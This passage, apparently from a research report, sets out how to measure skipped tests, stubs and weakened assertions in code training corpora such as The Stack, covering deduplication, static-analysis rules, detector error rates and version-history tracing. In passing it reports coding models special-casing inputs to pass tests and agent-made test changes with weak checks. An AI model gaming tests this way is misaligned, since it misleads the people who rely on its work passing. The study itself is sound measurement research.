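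### What the excluded files could change

Neither release of v3 contains the files that Hugging Face classed as non-permissive, so a comparison of the two releases can't show what their exclusion did to the rate of skipped tests. The possible effect is easy to calculate if one knows how many files are missing. Let $e$ be the excluded share of all files, $p_{\text{in}}$ the rate among the files that remain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate among the excluded ones. The rate before exclusion is

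$$p_{\text{all}} = p_{\text{in}} + e\,(p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{in}}).$$

If 5% of files are excluded, and 3% of those have a skipped test compared with 1% of the rest, the rate before exclusion is 1.1%, only 0.1 percentage points above the rate afterwards. The excluded share in v3 is unknown, but there are signs that it is modest. The copyleft licences among the twenty most common labels in v1 add up to about 2.6% of repositories, and Lozhkov and colleagues gave the relatively low volume of copyleft code as one reason for leaving it out. The share of files could be larger if copyleft projects tend to be big.

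One could estimate $p_{\text{out}}$ by running the same detector used on v3 on The Heap, a separate collection of non-permissively licensed code. The Heap was designed for evaluating models on code absent from open training sets. The two rates could then be compared, but a difference between them would have several possible causes besides the licence.

Copyleft projects may differ from permissive ones in age, size and programming language. If The Heap held relatively more C and less JavaScript, a comparison of overall rates would partly measure the difference between those languages. The Heap was also collected at a different time and under different rules, and files that duplicated those in existing open datasets were removed. This deduplication removes files that copyleft and permissive projects share, such as tests both have copied from a popular library.

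Comparing files in the same language, from repositories of similar age and popularity, would deal with some of these problems. Crawling a sample of copyleft repositories under v3's own rules and deduplicating them the same way would be better still. A researcher can use the formula above to decide whether this is worth the effort. If $e$ is 2%, even a large difference in rates hardly matters for the corpus as a whole.

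### How near-duplicate detection works

Programmers often copy code, so corpus makers put a good deal of effort into removing copies. Identical files are easy to find, because a hash function turns each file into a short fingerprint and identical files get the same one. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly 75% of the files collected, mostly from GitHub, were complete duplicates.

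Two files that differ by one line have unrelated fingerprints, so all three versions of The Stack use MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing to find near-duplicates.

1. The software splits each file into tokens, which here are roughly words, and lists every run of five consecutive tokens. Each file becomes a set of such runs.

2. The similarity of two files with sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. This is the Jaccard similarity:

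$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

3. Three billion files form more than $10^{18}$ pairs, too many to compare directly. MinHash therefore reduces each file to a short signature. A hash function gives every run a number that is effectively random, and the signature records the smallest number in the file. For any two files, the smallest number overall is equally likely to belong to any run in $A \cup B$. The two files have the same minimum exactly when that run is in both, which happens with probability $J$. The software repeats this with 256 hash functions, and the share of matching minimums is an estimate of $J$. At a true similarity of 0.7, its standard error is about 0.03.

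4. Locality-sensitive hashing selects the pairs worth checking. The software cuts each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and takes two files as a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. The probability of this is

$$1-(1-J^r)^b.$$

With 32 bands of 8 numbers, for example, the probability that two files match in at least one band is about 12% at a similarity of 0.5, 85% at 0.7 and almost 100% at 0.9.

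5. The software estimates the similarity of each candidate pair from the full signatures and accepts the pair if the estimate is at least 0.7.

6. It joins the accepted pairs into clusters. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C fall below the threshold. With both accepted pairs at 0.75, the similarity of A and C could be as low as 0.5.

The check in step 5 is new in v3. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, the v3 team also found that a bug had made v2 discard more files than intended. A rate measured on the deduplicated v2 release therefore describes a somewhat different set of files than the release's published rule implies. The report doesn't identify the files the bug removed, so nobody can correct old figures for the bug.

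The deduplication settings determine what counts as a copy. Even with a similarity threshold of 0.85, Kocetkov and colleagues removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files in v1 as near-duplicates. Huang and colleagues used 16 bands of 128 numbers. Two files become a candidate pair only if they agree on all 128 numbers in at least one band, so files with a similarity of 0.9 have about a 1 in 45,000 chance of being compared. Their near-duplicate step removed only 6% of file volume, much less than in v1, at least partly because these settings mostly caught much closer copies.

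### What removing copies does to a rate

An invented corpus has 10,000 files. One thousand are near-identical copies of a project template, the starter code that a tool generates for every new project, and the template contains a skipped test. The other 9,000 files are all distinct, and 90 of them contain a skipped test. Before deduplication, the share of files with a skipped test is

$$\frac{1000+90}{10000} = 10.9\%.$$

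If the software keeps one copy of the template, the share is

$$\frac{1+90}{9001} \approx 1.01\%.$$

Deduplication reduced the rate by a factor of almost eleven, even though it does not select files by whether they contain skipped tests. If the template had contained no skipped test, deduplication would have removed only clean files and raised the rate from 0.9% to 1.0%.

The general rule depends on which clusters are large. Let $n$ be the number of files in a cluster, counting a distinct file as a cluster of one, and let $y$ be 1 if the cluster's files show the pattern and 0 if they don't. If all the files in a cluster agree, then

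$$p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n,y)}{\bar n},$$

where $\bar n$ is the average cluster size and the covariance is taken over clusters. The rate falls if people copy files with the pattern more than other files, and it rises if they copy them less. Nobody seems to have published this covariance for skipped tests or weak assertions, so the direction is unknown. With the full release of v3, a researcher can calculate both rates from the same files.

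Some corpora stop halfway. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, describe a collection that keeps about half the files in each cluster and every file without a near-duplicate. Their rule would keep 500 copies of the template in the invented corpus:

| Treatment of copies | Files with a skipped test | All files | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy | 1,090 | 10,000 | 10.9% |
| Keep half of each cluster | 590 | 9,500 | 6.2% |
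| Keep one file per cluster | 91 | 9,001 | 1.0% |

The choice affects much of the data. Tu and colleagues had 7.11 billion file records after cleaning. They dropped about 0.47 billion that an earlier step had marked for deletion, and deduplication reduced the remaining 6.64 billion to 3.98 billion. The rule removes at most half of a cluster, so the 2.66 billion removed records came from clusters containing at least 5.3 billion records in total. This means that about 80% or more of the 6.64 billion records had a near-duplicate, though these near-duplicates may include identical copies.

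All three rates in the table are correct, but they measure different things. The 10.9% is the rate someone would find by opening files on GitHub at random. The relevant rate for a model is the one in the files its developers trained it on, so a study of imitation should use the training release or apply the developer's own deduplication rule.

### The surviving copy

A cluster can also contain both files that have the pattern and files that lack it. For example, a project may copy a test file from elsewhere and skip one of its tests, and the two versions can easily count as near-duplicates.

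Suppose a test file has $n$ tokens, all its five-token runs are different, and someone inserts a skip mark of $k$ tokens somewhere in the middle. The original has $n-4$ runs. The insertion breaks the four runs that crossed that point, which leaves $n-8$ shared runs, and the two files together have $n+k$ different runs. Their similarity is therefore

$$J = \frac{n-8}{n+k}.$$

The mark `@pytest.mark.skip` has three tokens if the software splits text at punctuation. Adding it to a 200-token file gives a version whose similarity to the original is 192/203, or about 0.95. The similarity reaches v3's threshold of 0.7 for any file of 34 tokens or more, so nearly all test files would qualify as near-duplicates of their skipped versions. Loosening a single assertion changes a file just as little.

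The v3 training release will usually keep only one of these two files. With Huang and colleagues' settings, the 200-token pair has about a 1.3% chance of becoming a candidate for deduplication, so both files would normally remain. The first corpus would then contain one test file and the second would contain two, one of which has a skipped test.

When deduplication keeps only one file from a group of near-duplicates, the rule for choosing it can determine the measured rate of skipped tests. Another hypothetical corpus has 400 pairs, each containing an original test file and a copy with one added skip marker. It also has 9,200 distinct files, 92 of which contain a skipped test.

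| Files kept | Files with a skipped test | All files | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both files in each pair | 492 | 10,000 | 4.9% |
| The original | 92 | 9,600 | 1.0% |
| The copy with the skip mark | 492 | 9,600 | 5.1% |

From each set of duplicates, Hugging Face keeps the file from the repository with the most stars for v3's training release. It breaks ties by preferring the repository with the most forks, then one with a permissive licence, then the oldest. When a small project copies tests from a famous library and disables the ones that fail, this rule will normally keep the library's version, and the skip marks will disappear from the training data. The rule would also keep a skip mark that the library's developers had added, even if all the small projects had removed it.

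Lozhkov and colleagues also gave priority to stars and forks for v2, but they broke ties in favour of the latest commit. If two copies are in repositories with no stars or forks, v2 would tend to keep the more recently changed one, while v3 would keep the one from the older repository if their licence labels match. If programmers add skip marks to a file as it ages, v2's rule would retain more of them. This is untested, but a researcher could check it with v3's full release by applying both rules to the same clusters and counting the skips each rule keeps.

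The clusters in the full release may also help identify weakened assertions. Each repository's snapshot has only one version of a file, but a cluster can include another version from a different repository. For example, one file might contain `assert total(cart) == 41.97` and another `assert total(cart) > 0`. The file dates may suggest which came first, though Hugging Face warns that they are only as accurate as GitHub's metadata. Such pairs could provide real examples of weakening on a large scale, but they can't be used to measure its rate, because most files have no copy that preserves an earlier version, and the crawler skipped most forks.

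### How much of a corpus is test code

Skipped tests and weak assertions occur in test functions, so their share of a corpus depends on how much of the corpus is test code. The best available count comes from Rao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *CAT-LM Training Language Models on Aligned Code And Tests*. They collected Python and Java repositories from GitHub to train a model that writes tests. After removing identical files, they had the following:

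| | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 5,101,457 | 10,418,609 |
| Test files | 972,644 | 2,038,113 |
| Share of test files | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Repositories | 147,970 | 48,882 |
| Repositories without tests | 84,186 (57%) | 15,128 (31%) |

About one file in five is a test file in both languages, but this figure can't be generalised to all of GitHub, because Rao and colleagues included only repositories with at least ten stars and some activity after 1 January 2020, and excluded forks. They checked a few projects by hand and found that popular ones tended to be better tested, which agrees with earlier research. Even in this selection, more than half of the Python repositories had no tests. The Stack has no minimum number of stars for ordinary repositories. The first three in Hugging Face's preview of v3 are a weekend exercise from a training course, a practice navigation bar and a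 music survey. None of them has any stars, though three repositories are too few to represent the dataset.

The selection is also small. Its 5.10 million Python files come to about 5% of the 106.91 million that Kocetkov and colleagues found under all licences. Suppose that popular, active repositories supply 5% of all Python files and that 19.1% of those files are tests. If tests make up 5% of the files everywhere else, the overall share is

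$$0.05 \times 19.1\% + 0.95 \times 5\% \approx 5.7\%.$$

If they make up 15% elsewhere, it is 15.2%. The result depends almost entirely on the repositories that Rao and colleagues did not collect.

Kocetkov and colleagues made a rougher count without a star limit. They searched permissively licensed Python files for phrases such as "test file" in the first five lines, or for frequent use of the words "test" or "config" further down. The search selected 15% of the files, which held 23% of the data by volume. However, it combined tests with configuration files, and they don't report how many files it missed or selected wrongly. The 15% therefore suggests that tests are a substantial minority of Python files, but it can't be used as an upper or lower limit on their share.

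This uncertainty carries over to any rate per Python file. Lozhkov and colleagues' largest v2 training set has 56.19 million Python files. If 19.1% are test files, there are 10.7 million of them, and if 5.7% are, there are 3.2 million. If 1% of test files contain a skipped test, the training set has about 107,000 such files in the first case (0.19% of all Python files) and 32,000 in the second (0.06%).

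An overall rate across languages would be even harder to interpret, because corpus makers also change the mix of languages. Lozhkov and colleagues cut Java from 548 to 200 gigabytes (154.28 million to 62.27 million files) between the deduplicated release of v2 and the training set, while Python hardly changed. If Java and Python programmers skip tests at different rates, that cut alone would change the combined rate, so a study should report each language separately.

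## Finding the patterns by static analysis

Nobody can read the billions of files in The Stack, so a program has to find the likely cases. Static analysis means examining code without running it. A static detector finds the test files, then the test functions inside them, and then applies one rule for each pattern. It can pass doubtful cases to a slower, more careful reader. Mistakes in one stage carry into the next, so if the detector misses a test file, no later rule can find the skipped tests in it.

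### Finding the tests

The crudest way to find test files is to look for "test" in the file name. This also matches `latest.py` and `contest.py`, and it misses tests in files with other names. *Automating Test Case Identification in Java Open Source Projects on GitHub* (Madeja, Porubän and colleagues, 2021) measured how many tests are missed this way in 38 projects. The paper's program counted 363,730 test cases in 170,076 files with the word "test" in the name or contents. Searching only file names would have missed 17,440 of these test cases (about 5%). Searching whole paths, which include the directory names, would have missed 3,855 (about 1%).

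False matches seem to be the smaller problem, at least in Python. *PyNose* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) checked 100 random Python files with "test" in the name. Ninety-six contained tests, and the other four contained test helper code.

Milanese, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, identified test files by combining file paths, imports of testing frameworks, and keywords such as annotations and assertions. They developed rules for Java, JavaScript, Python and TypeScript by reading 370 pull requests, then tested the rules on a second sample of 370, which two people had labelled independently. Precision, the share of files flagged as tests that were tests, was 0.988. Recall, the share of test files that the rules found, was 0.982. The few false positives were mostly programs for testing other people's code, and the rules missed only custom tests that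 followed no standard pattern.

These figures are excellent, but both samples came from repositories with at least 500 stars, where people tend to follow conventions. Most repositories in The Stack are less popular. Somebody practising alone may write a test as a script that prints a number, and the rules would probably miss it. Madeja and colleagues found that 15% of their files had a `main` function and no testing framework, and their program recognised test cases in only 6% of those. Some of these files were ordinary production code, so the number of missed tests is unknown. Researchers studying a corpus should label a few hundred of its files before relying on published recall.

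The next stage is to find the test functions, which form the denominator. Their form depends on the framework. In JUnit 3, a test is a public method whose name starts with `test`, and in JUnit 4 it is a method with an `@Test` annotation. In TestNG, another Java framework, one annotation on a class makes all its public methods tests. Madeja and colleagues' program chooses between these rules by reading the import lines. It first deletes all comments, which is reasonable for counting active tests but removes the commented-out tests that count as skipped under the codebook. To recover them, a detector can strip the comment signs from each block of comment lines and check whether the remaining text parses as a test function.

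### Text search, syntax trees and builds

The simplest detector is a text search. Suppose it looks for `@pytest.mark.skip` in this file:

```python
from pytest import mark

# TODO: add @pytest.mark.skip on Windows
def test_open():
    assert open_log("a.txt").ready

@mark.skip(reason="needs a server")
def test_fetch():
    assert fetch("/status") == 200
```

The search matches the comment above the first, active test and misses the second, skipped test. It would also match `@pytest.mark.skipif`, which marks a conditional skip, because that name contains the search term.

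A parser avoids these mistakes by turning the text into a syntax tree, in which each mark belongs to a particular function and comments are separate items. A rule that works on the tree can read the import line and infer that `mark.skip` means `pytest.mark.skip`. Tree-sitter is a widely used open-source parser for many languages. It handles one file at a time and carries on after a syntax error, which is useful for a corpus with a lot of old code. Python 3's own parser rejects a whole file because of one Python 2 `print "done"`. A tree-sitter query for functions that contain `pass` and nothing else takes one line:

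```
(function_definition body: (block . (pass_statement) .))
```

A text search for `pass` would also return every error handler that uses it to ignore an error. Semgrep, another tool that matches syntax, lets researchers write the pattern as a code fragment with gaps. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) chose Semgrep for scanning training data because it works on raw snippets without compiling them.

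Some questions need more than one file:

```java
class InvoiceTest extends LedgerTestBase {
    @Test void totals() { verifyLedger(load("may.csv")); }
}
```

Whether this test checks anything depends on `verifyLedger`, which it inherits from a class defined elsewhere. A compiler with the whole project and its libraries can find that method. Analysers such as CodeQL can then follow the call, but they often require the project to compile.

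For most of a corpus, nobody can meet that requirement. The corpus doesn't include the outside libraries, and a project may not record which versions it needs. Licence filtering and deduplication may have removed some of the project's own files, including `LedgerTestBase`. Even complete projects are hard to build. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied 391 repositories, all in Java because its standard build tools make large-scale builds feasible, but could build only 95 (24%). All 391 had recent, merged pull requests, so abandoned student projects would presumably build less often.

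It makes more sense to run syntax-tree rules on the whole corpus and try to build a small sample than to measure only the projects that build. Those projects are probably better maintained than the rest, and their tests may be too. Building the sample would show how many tests of the `verifyLedger` kind have a real assertion.

### A rule for skips

```
for each test function f:
    for each mark m on f, on its class or on the whole file:
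        name = full name of m, using the file's imports
        if name is an unconditional skip:
            report f, "unconditional", reason given in m
        else if name is a conditional skip:
            c = the condition under which m skips f
            if c is always true:
                report f, "unconditional", reason given in m
            else if c is not a constant:
                report f, "conditional", c, reason given in m
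    s = first top-level statement in f that is
        an assertion, a skip call or a return
    if s is a skip call, or a return with assertions after it:
        report f, "unconditional", reason given in s
```

The condition is easy to misread because *unittest* has both `skipIf`, which skips a test when the condition is true, and `skipUnless`, which skips it when the condition is false. The rule as written also misses a `pytest.skip()` inside an `if`, so it needs another line to report this as a conditional skip. Storing the reason and the condition adds almost no overhead and saves the annotators from looking them up later.

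False positives come mostly from marks that cover less than the whole test. In pytest, a programmer can run one test on twenty inputs and put a skip mark on only one of them, and a rule that doesn't check what the mark covers will count the whole test as skipped. A rule can also wrongly flag a helper function that has a skip mark but that no test runner would have run.

The rule's misses are more serious. Many projects define their own skip marks, like the imported `@minversion` mentioned earlier. The rule finds none of the tests under these marks, because the word "skip" appears only in the file that defines the mark. If the corpus still contains both that file and the test file, a second pass can collect the definitions and search the rest of the repository for their names.

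Projects can also switch tests off in a configuration file. The line `addopts = --ignore=tests/legacy` in pytest's settings disables a whole directory, and Maven, a Java build tool, has a `skipTests` setting that disables all tests. The test files themselves look normal, so it is probably best to search the configuration files separately and report the share of repositories with such a setting. One line may disable thousands of tests, which would dominate a count by function.

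### A rule for stubs

```
for each function f outside the test files:
    ignore f if it belongs to an interface, a Protocol class or a .pyi file,
        if it is abstract or an @overload signature,
        or if a subclass in this file overrides it
    body = statements of f, without docstring and comments
    if body only raises a "not implemented" error:
        kind = "raising"
    else if body is empty, pass, ... or the return of a constant:
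        kind = "silent"
    else:
        ignore f
    evidence = a TODO comment, a docstring that describes a result,
               or a caller in this file that uses the result
    if there is evidence:  report f, kind, evidence
    else:                  report f, kind, "undecided"
```

Two of the exclusions are specific to Python. A `Protocol` class lists the methods that other classes should have, and an `@overload` signature describes one way to call a function whose real body comes later. Both normally have `...` where a body would go.

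The rule's evidence can mislead, as it does here:

```python
def file_extension(self):
    """Return the extension of the files this exporter writes."""
    return ".csv"
```

A rule for silent stubs reports a function if its docstring describes a result but it returns a constant regardless of its arguments. Such a function can be finished and correct, in which case the report is a false positive. Base-class methods that raise `NotImplementedError` also cause false positives when the subclasses that override them are in other files.

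The rule also misses stubs that contain almost any extra statement, such as a body that prints "not done yet" and then returns 0. It misses functions that return their input unchanged, and functions that special-case an input, as coding models sometimes do, with `if year == 1900: return False` followed by another constant. The rule could allow more statements, but it would then start to flag short functions that work.

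### A rule for missing and weak assertions

```
for each test function f:
    checks = assertions in f and in the functions of this file that f calls
    if there are no checks:
        if f calls an outside function named assert..., check...,
           verify... or expect...:
            report f, "undecidable", name of that function
        else:
            report f, "no assertion"
    else if every check is trivial:
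        report f, "weak assertion", checks

trivial checks:
    a constant, as in assert True
    a value compared with itself
    "is not None", "has this type", "is not empty"
    a tolerance that accepts zero when the expected value is not zero
```

Assertions inside helper functions cause many of the false positives. In the IntelliJ code editor's repository, Madeja and colleagues found tests that only call a general method named `doTest()`. This method loads the input from a file named after the test, and they had to read several classes to follow the comparison. The rule would report all of these tests as having no assertion, because `doTest` isn't on its list of names. Adding the name fixes the problem for this project, but other projects will use different names. A useful safeguard is to list the outside functions that tests call most often and have a person review the top few hundred.

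The list of trivial checks also has exceptions. Python's `re.match` returns `None` when a text doesn't fit a pattern, so `assert re.match(pattern, line) is not None` properly tests whether the line fits. Boolean checks are even harder to classify. Banik's text-search classifier for changes made by coding agents rates a test as weak if it has only Boolean assertions. It would therefore rate a test with only `assertFalse(is_leap(1900))` as weak, although the codebook doesn't treat that assertion as weak.

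The rule misses assertions that are useless for less obvious reasons. If `p` is a probability, `assert 0 <= p <= 1` accepts every valid answer. A test may also replace the component it is supposed to check with a test double that returns the expected answer. A reader has to understand what the program is for to notice either problem.

### How often the rules are wrong

To measure a detector's errors, people label a sample and compare their labels with the detector's output. Each item is a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN), and three ratios summarise the result:

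$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and many papers call it recall. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Madeja and colleagues give all four counts for their test-function finder:

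| | Flagged as a test | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Is a test | 19,600 | 62 |
| Is not a test | 815 | 8,498 |

The program's sensitivity is 99.7%, its specificity 91.2% and its precision 96.0%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers developed the program while inspecting the same files. They also report that it identified 95.72% of test cases correctly, which doesn't match the counts.

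Precision depends on how common the pattern is, so it doesn't carry over from one corpus to another. If the prevalence is $P$, the sensitivity $Se$ and the specificity $Sp$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{Se\,P}{Se\,P+(1-Sp)(1-P)}.$$

About 68% of the methods in the table are tests. On files where only 10% of methods are tests, the program would have a precision of 56% if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

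Improta observed this effect when using Semgrep's security rules to find insecure Python snippets planted in a training set of 1,200. When 5% of the snippets were insecure, Semgrep found 35 of 60 and raised 80 false alarms, for a precision of 30%. When 20% were insecure, it found 149 of 240 and raised 38 false alarms, for a precision of 80%. Sensitivity changed little, from 58% to 62%. Prevalence explains only part of the improvement in precision, because the false-alarm rate among secure snippets also fell, from 7% to 4%. Had it stayed at 7%, precision would have reached about 69%.

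Skipped tests may well be rare, and when a pattern is rare, even a small false positive rate can greatly inflate its measured frequency. Suppose 1% of test functions are skipped and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 1.94% of functions, about twice the true rate, and about half of those are false positives. Correcting the measured rate for such errors requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity for that pattern, measured on similar code.

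### What PyNose's accuracy figures cover

Wang and colleagues built PyNose, a plugin for the code editor PyCharm, to find test smells, which are signs of poor design in tests. It uses the editor's own parser to collect every class derived from *unittest*'s `TestCase`, even if the file imports `TestCase` under another name, and runs a separate checker for each of 18 smells. To evaluate it, three of the researchers labelled 37 test files from eight projects, containing 468 test cases, and resolved disagreements by discussion. PyNose averaged 94.0% precision and 95.8% recall across all the smells.

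It would be tempting to borrow PyNose for a corpus study and quote those two numbers as its error rates. But the average gives each smell a weight according to how often it occurred, and the smells closest to test weakening hardly occurred at all:

| Smell | What PyNose looks for | Groups of tests with the smell | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored Test | `@unittest.skip` | 3 | 100% | 100% |
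| Empty Test | no executable statement | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant Assertion | `assertTrue(True)`, or a value compared with itself | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Unknown Test | no assertion | 10 | 83.3% | 100% |
| All 18 smells | | 165 | 94.0% | 95.8% |

These four smells account for 16 of the 165 cases, while one other smell, several assertions without explanatory messages, accounts for 42. If PyNose had missed all three groups with a skipped test, the average recall would still have been about 94%. Finding all three is also weak evidence that PyNose detects skipped tests reliably, because a detector that finds only 37% of them has a 5% chance of finding three out of three. PyNose has no rule for stubbed functions, so the average doesn't cover them.

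The skip rule is also much narrower than the codebook's definition. It covers one decorator and leaves out conditional skips, skip calls and everything in pytest. The two false alarms for Unknown Test occurred because the tests used pytest's assertions, which PyNose doesn't recognise. More importantly, PyNose ignores tests written as plain functions, the usual style in pytest. Wang and colleagues found at least one *unittest* test in only 248 of 450 mature Python projects.

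In another mistake, PyNose overlooked a test whose name began with an underscore, while a human labeller counted it as a test. The codebook counts a test hidden this way as skipped, so PyNose missed a skipped test.

### A language model as a second reader

The rules leave undecided many cases that a person could settle by reading the file, such as the `file_extension` function above. A language model can do some of that reading. The rules first flag every plausible case, including many wrong ones. The model then receives the whole file with the codebook's instructions and returns a label and the line that justifies it.

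In a hypothetical set of 100,000 test functions, 1,000 have a certain pattern. The rule finds 980 of them and wrongly flags 2,970 other functions, so its precision is about 25%. If a model then checks the flagged functions, keeping 95% of the true cases and rejecting 90% of the false ones, 931 true cases and 297 false ones remain. Precision rises to 76%, and the model reads only 3,950 functions instead of 100,000. However, the model loses 49 true cases and can't recover the 20 that the rule missed, which is a reason to make the rules broad.

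The closest evidence on how well models do this concerns ordinary code smells. *Beyond Strict Rules* (2026) compared four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini, with conventional tools on nine smells in 30 Java projects. It used the judgements of 76 developers on 268 candidates. The models did well on structurally simple smells, such as overlong classes or methods. A vote among the four models and two conventional tools gave the highest recall. These results are only mildly encouraging, because judging whether a constant return value is a placeholder seems harder than judging whether a method is too long, but newer models may do better.

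Researchers therefore need to check the model against human labels for each pattern:

1. They adjust the instructions on one set of labelled functions, then fix both the wording and the exact version of the model.
2. Two annotators label a fresh random sample without seeing the model's answers. The sample has to include functions that the rules didn't flag, or the misses will stay invisible.
3. For each label and language, the researchers publish the full table of human labels against final labels, and calculate sensitivity and specificity from it.

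Banik reports that the text-search classifier agreed with the human labels on 86.7% of 384 changes to test files. The classifier has eight categories, five of which count as weak, and the agreement figure doesn't show which ones were confused. The headline rate of 80.2% weak or missing checks would be right if every error mixed up two weak categories, but the true rate could be about 67% if every error were a strong check labelled weak. A table comparing the classifier's labels with the human labels, category by category, would show which errors occurred.

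The sample should contain many undecidable cases. A model prompted for the motive behind a skip will usually give one, perhaps even when the file contains no evidence for it. If human annotators label 40% of skips "undecidable" and the model labels only 5% that way, the model is assigning motives without evidence.

### Comparing two versions of a test

A program needs the file from before and after a change to tell whether an assertion was weakened or was weak from the start. It can get both versions from a repository's history or a pull request.

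1. The program parses both versions and pairs the test functions with the same class and name.
2. It pairs the leftover functions by the similarity of their bodies, since somebody may have renamed them. An old test with no partner has gone, and deletions need a count of their own.
3. Within each pair of tests, it matches the assertions that check the same expression, such as `total(cart)`.
4. It compares the results that the old and new assertions accept, and reports any weakening.

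Pairing by function matters because a file's assertion count can rise even when one of its tests is weakened. If a commit removes one assertion from an old test and adds a new test with two, the file gains an assertion but the old test checks less. Milanese and colleagues classified changes by file in their first study and by individual test method in the follow-up.

The last step depends on the kind of edit:

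| Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `assertEqual(total, 41.97)` | `assertGreater(total, 0)` | weakened |
| `assertRaises(ValueError)` | `assertRaises(Exception)` | weakened |
| an assertion that always runs | the same assertion inside `if result.ready:` | weakened |
| two assertions | only the first of them | weakened, unless the first implies the second |
| `assertEqual(total, 3)` | `assertEqual(total, 4)` | changed, but as strict as before |
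| `assertIn(name, users)` | `assertTrue(name in users)` | no change in strictness |

To tell whether a changed tolerance weakens an assertion, the analysis program has to calculate the error the test allows before and after the change. Suppose a programmer replaces an absolute tolerance of 0.01 with a relative tolerance of 0.001. If the expected value is 100, the test used to accept errors up to 0.01 and now accepts errors up to 0.1, even though the new tolerance is a smaller number. The program can't compare the two limits if the expected value is a variable.

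The last row of the table shows a common false positive. Wang and colleagues searched the histories of 450 Python projects for test edits that recurred across projects. Of the 159 kinds of edit that appeared in at least three projects, 70 changed assertions. Seven kinds replaced a specific assertion with a more general one that checks the same thing, as in that row. The commit messages show that some programmers did this because Python 2.6 lacked the newer, more specific assertions. A detector that compared only the names of the assertions would report all seven kinds as weakenings.

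Other edits did loosen the check. In six projects, programmers replaced an exact comparison with a pattern that allows variations in the text, and one of them explained that it was "a more permissive comparison" for error messages. In another common edit, programmers replaced a single correct value with a list of acceptable ones. Programmers in unrelated projects evidently weaken assertions in similar ways, and at least some of these cases look innocent. The study doesn't give a rate, because it counted only kinds of edit that recurred and didn't count the assertions that stayed the same.

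Version comparison also produces false positives. Splitting a long test into two removes assertions from the original and adds them to the new test, so the analyser should check whether a missing assertion appears elsewhere in the same commit before reporting a loss. A loosened check may also follow a deliberate change to the code being tested. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese and colleagues linked a test change to production code only if the same pull request changed code related to that test. This link would help separate tests that changed along with the code from tests that changed alone, though a programmer can also break a function while changing it and loosen its test in the same pull request.

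### Version histories for The Stack v2

A corpus file can be traced to its version history even though the corpus leaves that history out. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) did this for v2 to find training files with known bugs. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, identifies each version of a file by a fingerprint of its contents, and v2 lists these fingerprints. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked them up in World of Code, a research archive that covers nearly all public version histories and holds more than 26 billion file versions. For every commit that changes a file, the archive can supply the fingerprints of the old and new versions. If any project in the archive had replaced a corpus file with a newer version, they could find the replacement without opening the file.

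They then searched the commit messages for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error", and treated a match as a sign that the older version was faulty. They ran this on two lists of files from v2, using a random sample of one in 128 for most of the counts:

| | Full list | Small, deduplicated list |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the list | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| No commit found | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Has an older version | 35.6% | 42.2% |
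| Is the first version | 61.8% | 55.3% |
| Has a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of files with newer versions that a "fix" commit replaced | 17.3% | 14.4% |

The small list also included 19,944 files with a newer version that fixes a publicly catalogued security vulnerability. The full list is much shorter than the 3.28 billion files BigCode gives for v2, and only 26% of the small list overlapped with it, so it isn't clear which part of the dataset these percentages describe.

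For test weakening, the row about older versions matters most, because finding a weakened assertion requires an earlier version of the file that was stricter. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked instead for later versions that repair a file. At least 55% of the files have no earlier version, so nobody can tell from public history whether they were weakened. If test files resemble the rest, a sample of 10,000 test files from the full list would include about 3,600 with an earlier version, and a program could apply the steps above to those.

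Even with a repository's commit history, the method would miss some weakened assertions. A programmer may loosen a check before first committing the file, or combine several commits into one, which removes the versions in between. Moving a file and editing it in the same commit can also make the file look new. Fingerprints show only that two versions differ, so the program has to fetch and parse both to find out whether a test changed.

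The keyword search is a poor way to find weakened tests. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 commits by hand and found three that weren't clearly bug fixes. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The word "fix" is especially unreliable in commits that change tests. A programmer who loosens an assertion until it passes may well write "fix failing test", and the search would then label the stricter version as buggy. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest replacing old files in training data with their newer versions, which in this case would put the weakened test into the corpus.

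## What published counts already show

A literature search in 2026 found no published rate of skipped tests, stubs or weakened assertions for The Stack or any similar corpus. One may exist as a side result in a paper on another topic, which a search could easily miss. The nearest published counts are either of other faults in the right corpus or of tests in small or unusual sets of projects. They can still provide planning values, rough guesses at a rate that help a researcher decide how many files to sample.

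### Faulty functions in The Stack

The closest precedent is *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), which ran a static checker over 4,413,130 Python functions from The Stack and found at least one fault in 219,723 of them (4.98%).

They wanted to know whether faulty training code makes a model write faulty code, so they needed functions paired with English descriptions. They began with about 24 million Python files. This is close to the 23.58 million that passed v1's licence filter, so they probably used the release that still contains near-duplicates. They then narrowed the functions down:

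| Step | Functions left |
|---|---|
| Extract every function that has a docstring | about 73 million |
| Clean the docstrings, and drop those with links, non-ASCII characters or fewer than ten words | about 8 million |
| Drop functions that contain only `pass`, and functions with "test" in the name | about 7 million |
| Drop long descriptions and long functions | 5,516,412 |
| Take 80% for training | 4,413,130 |

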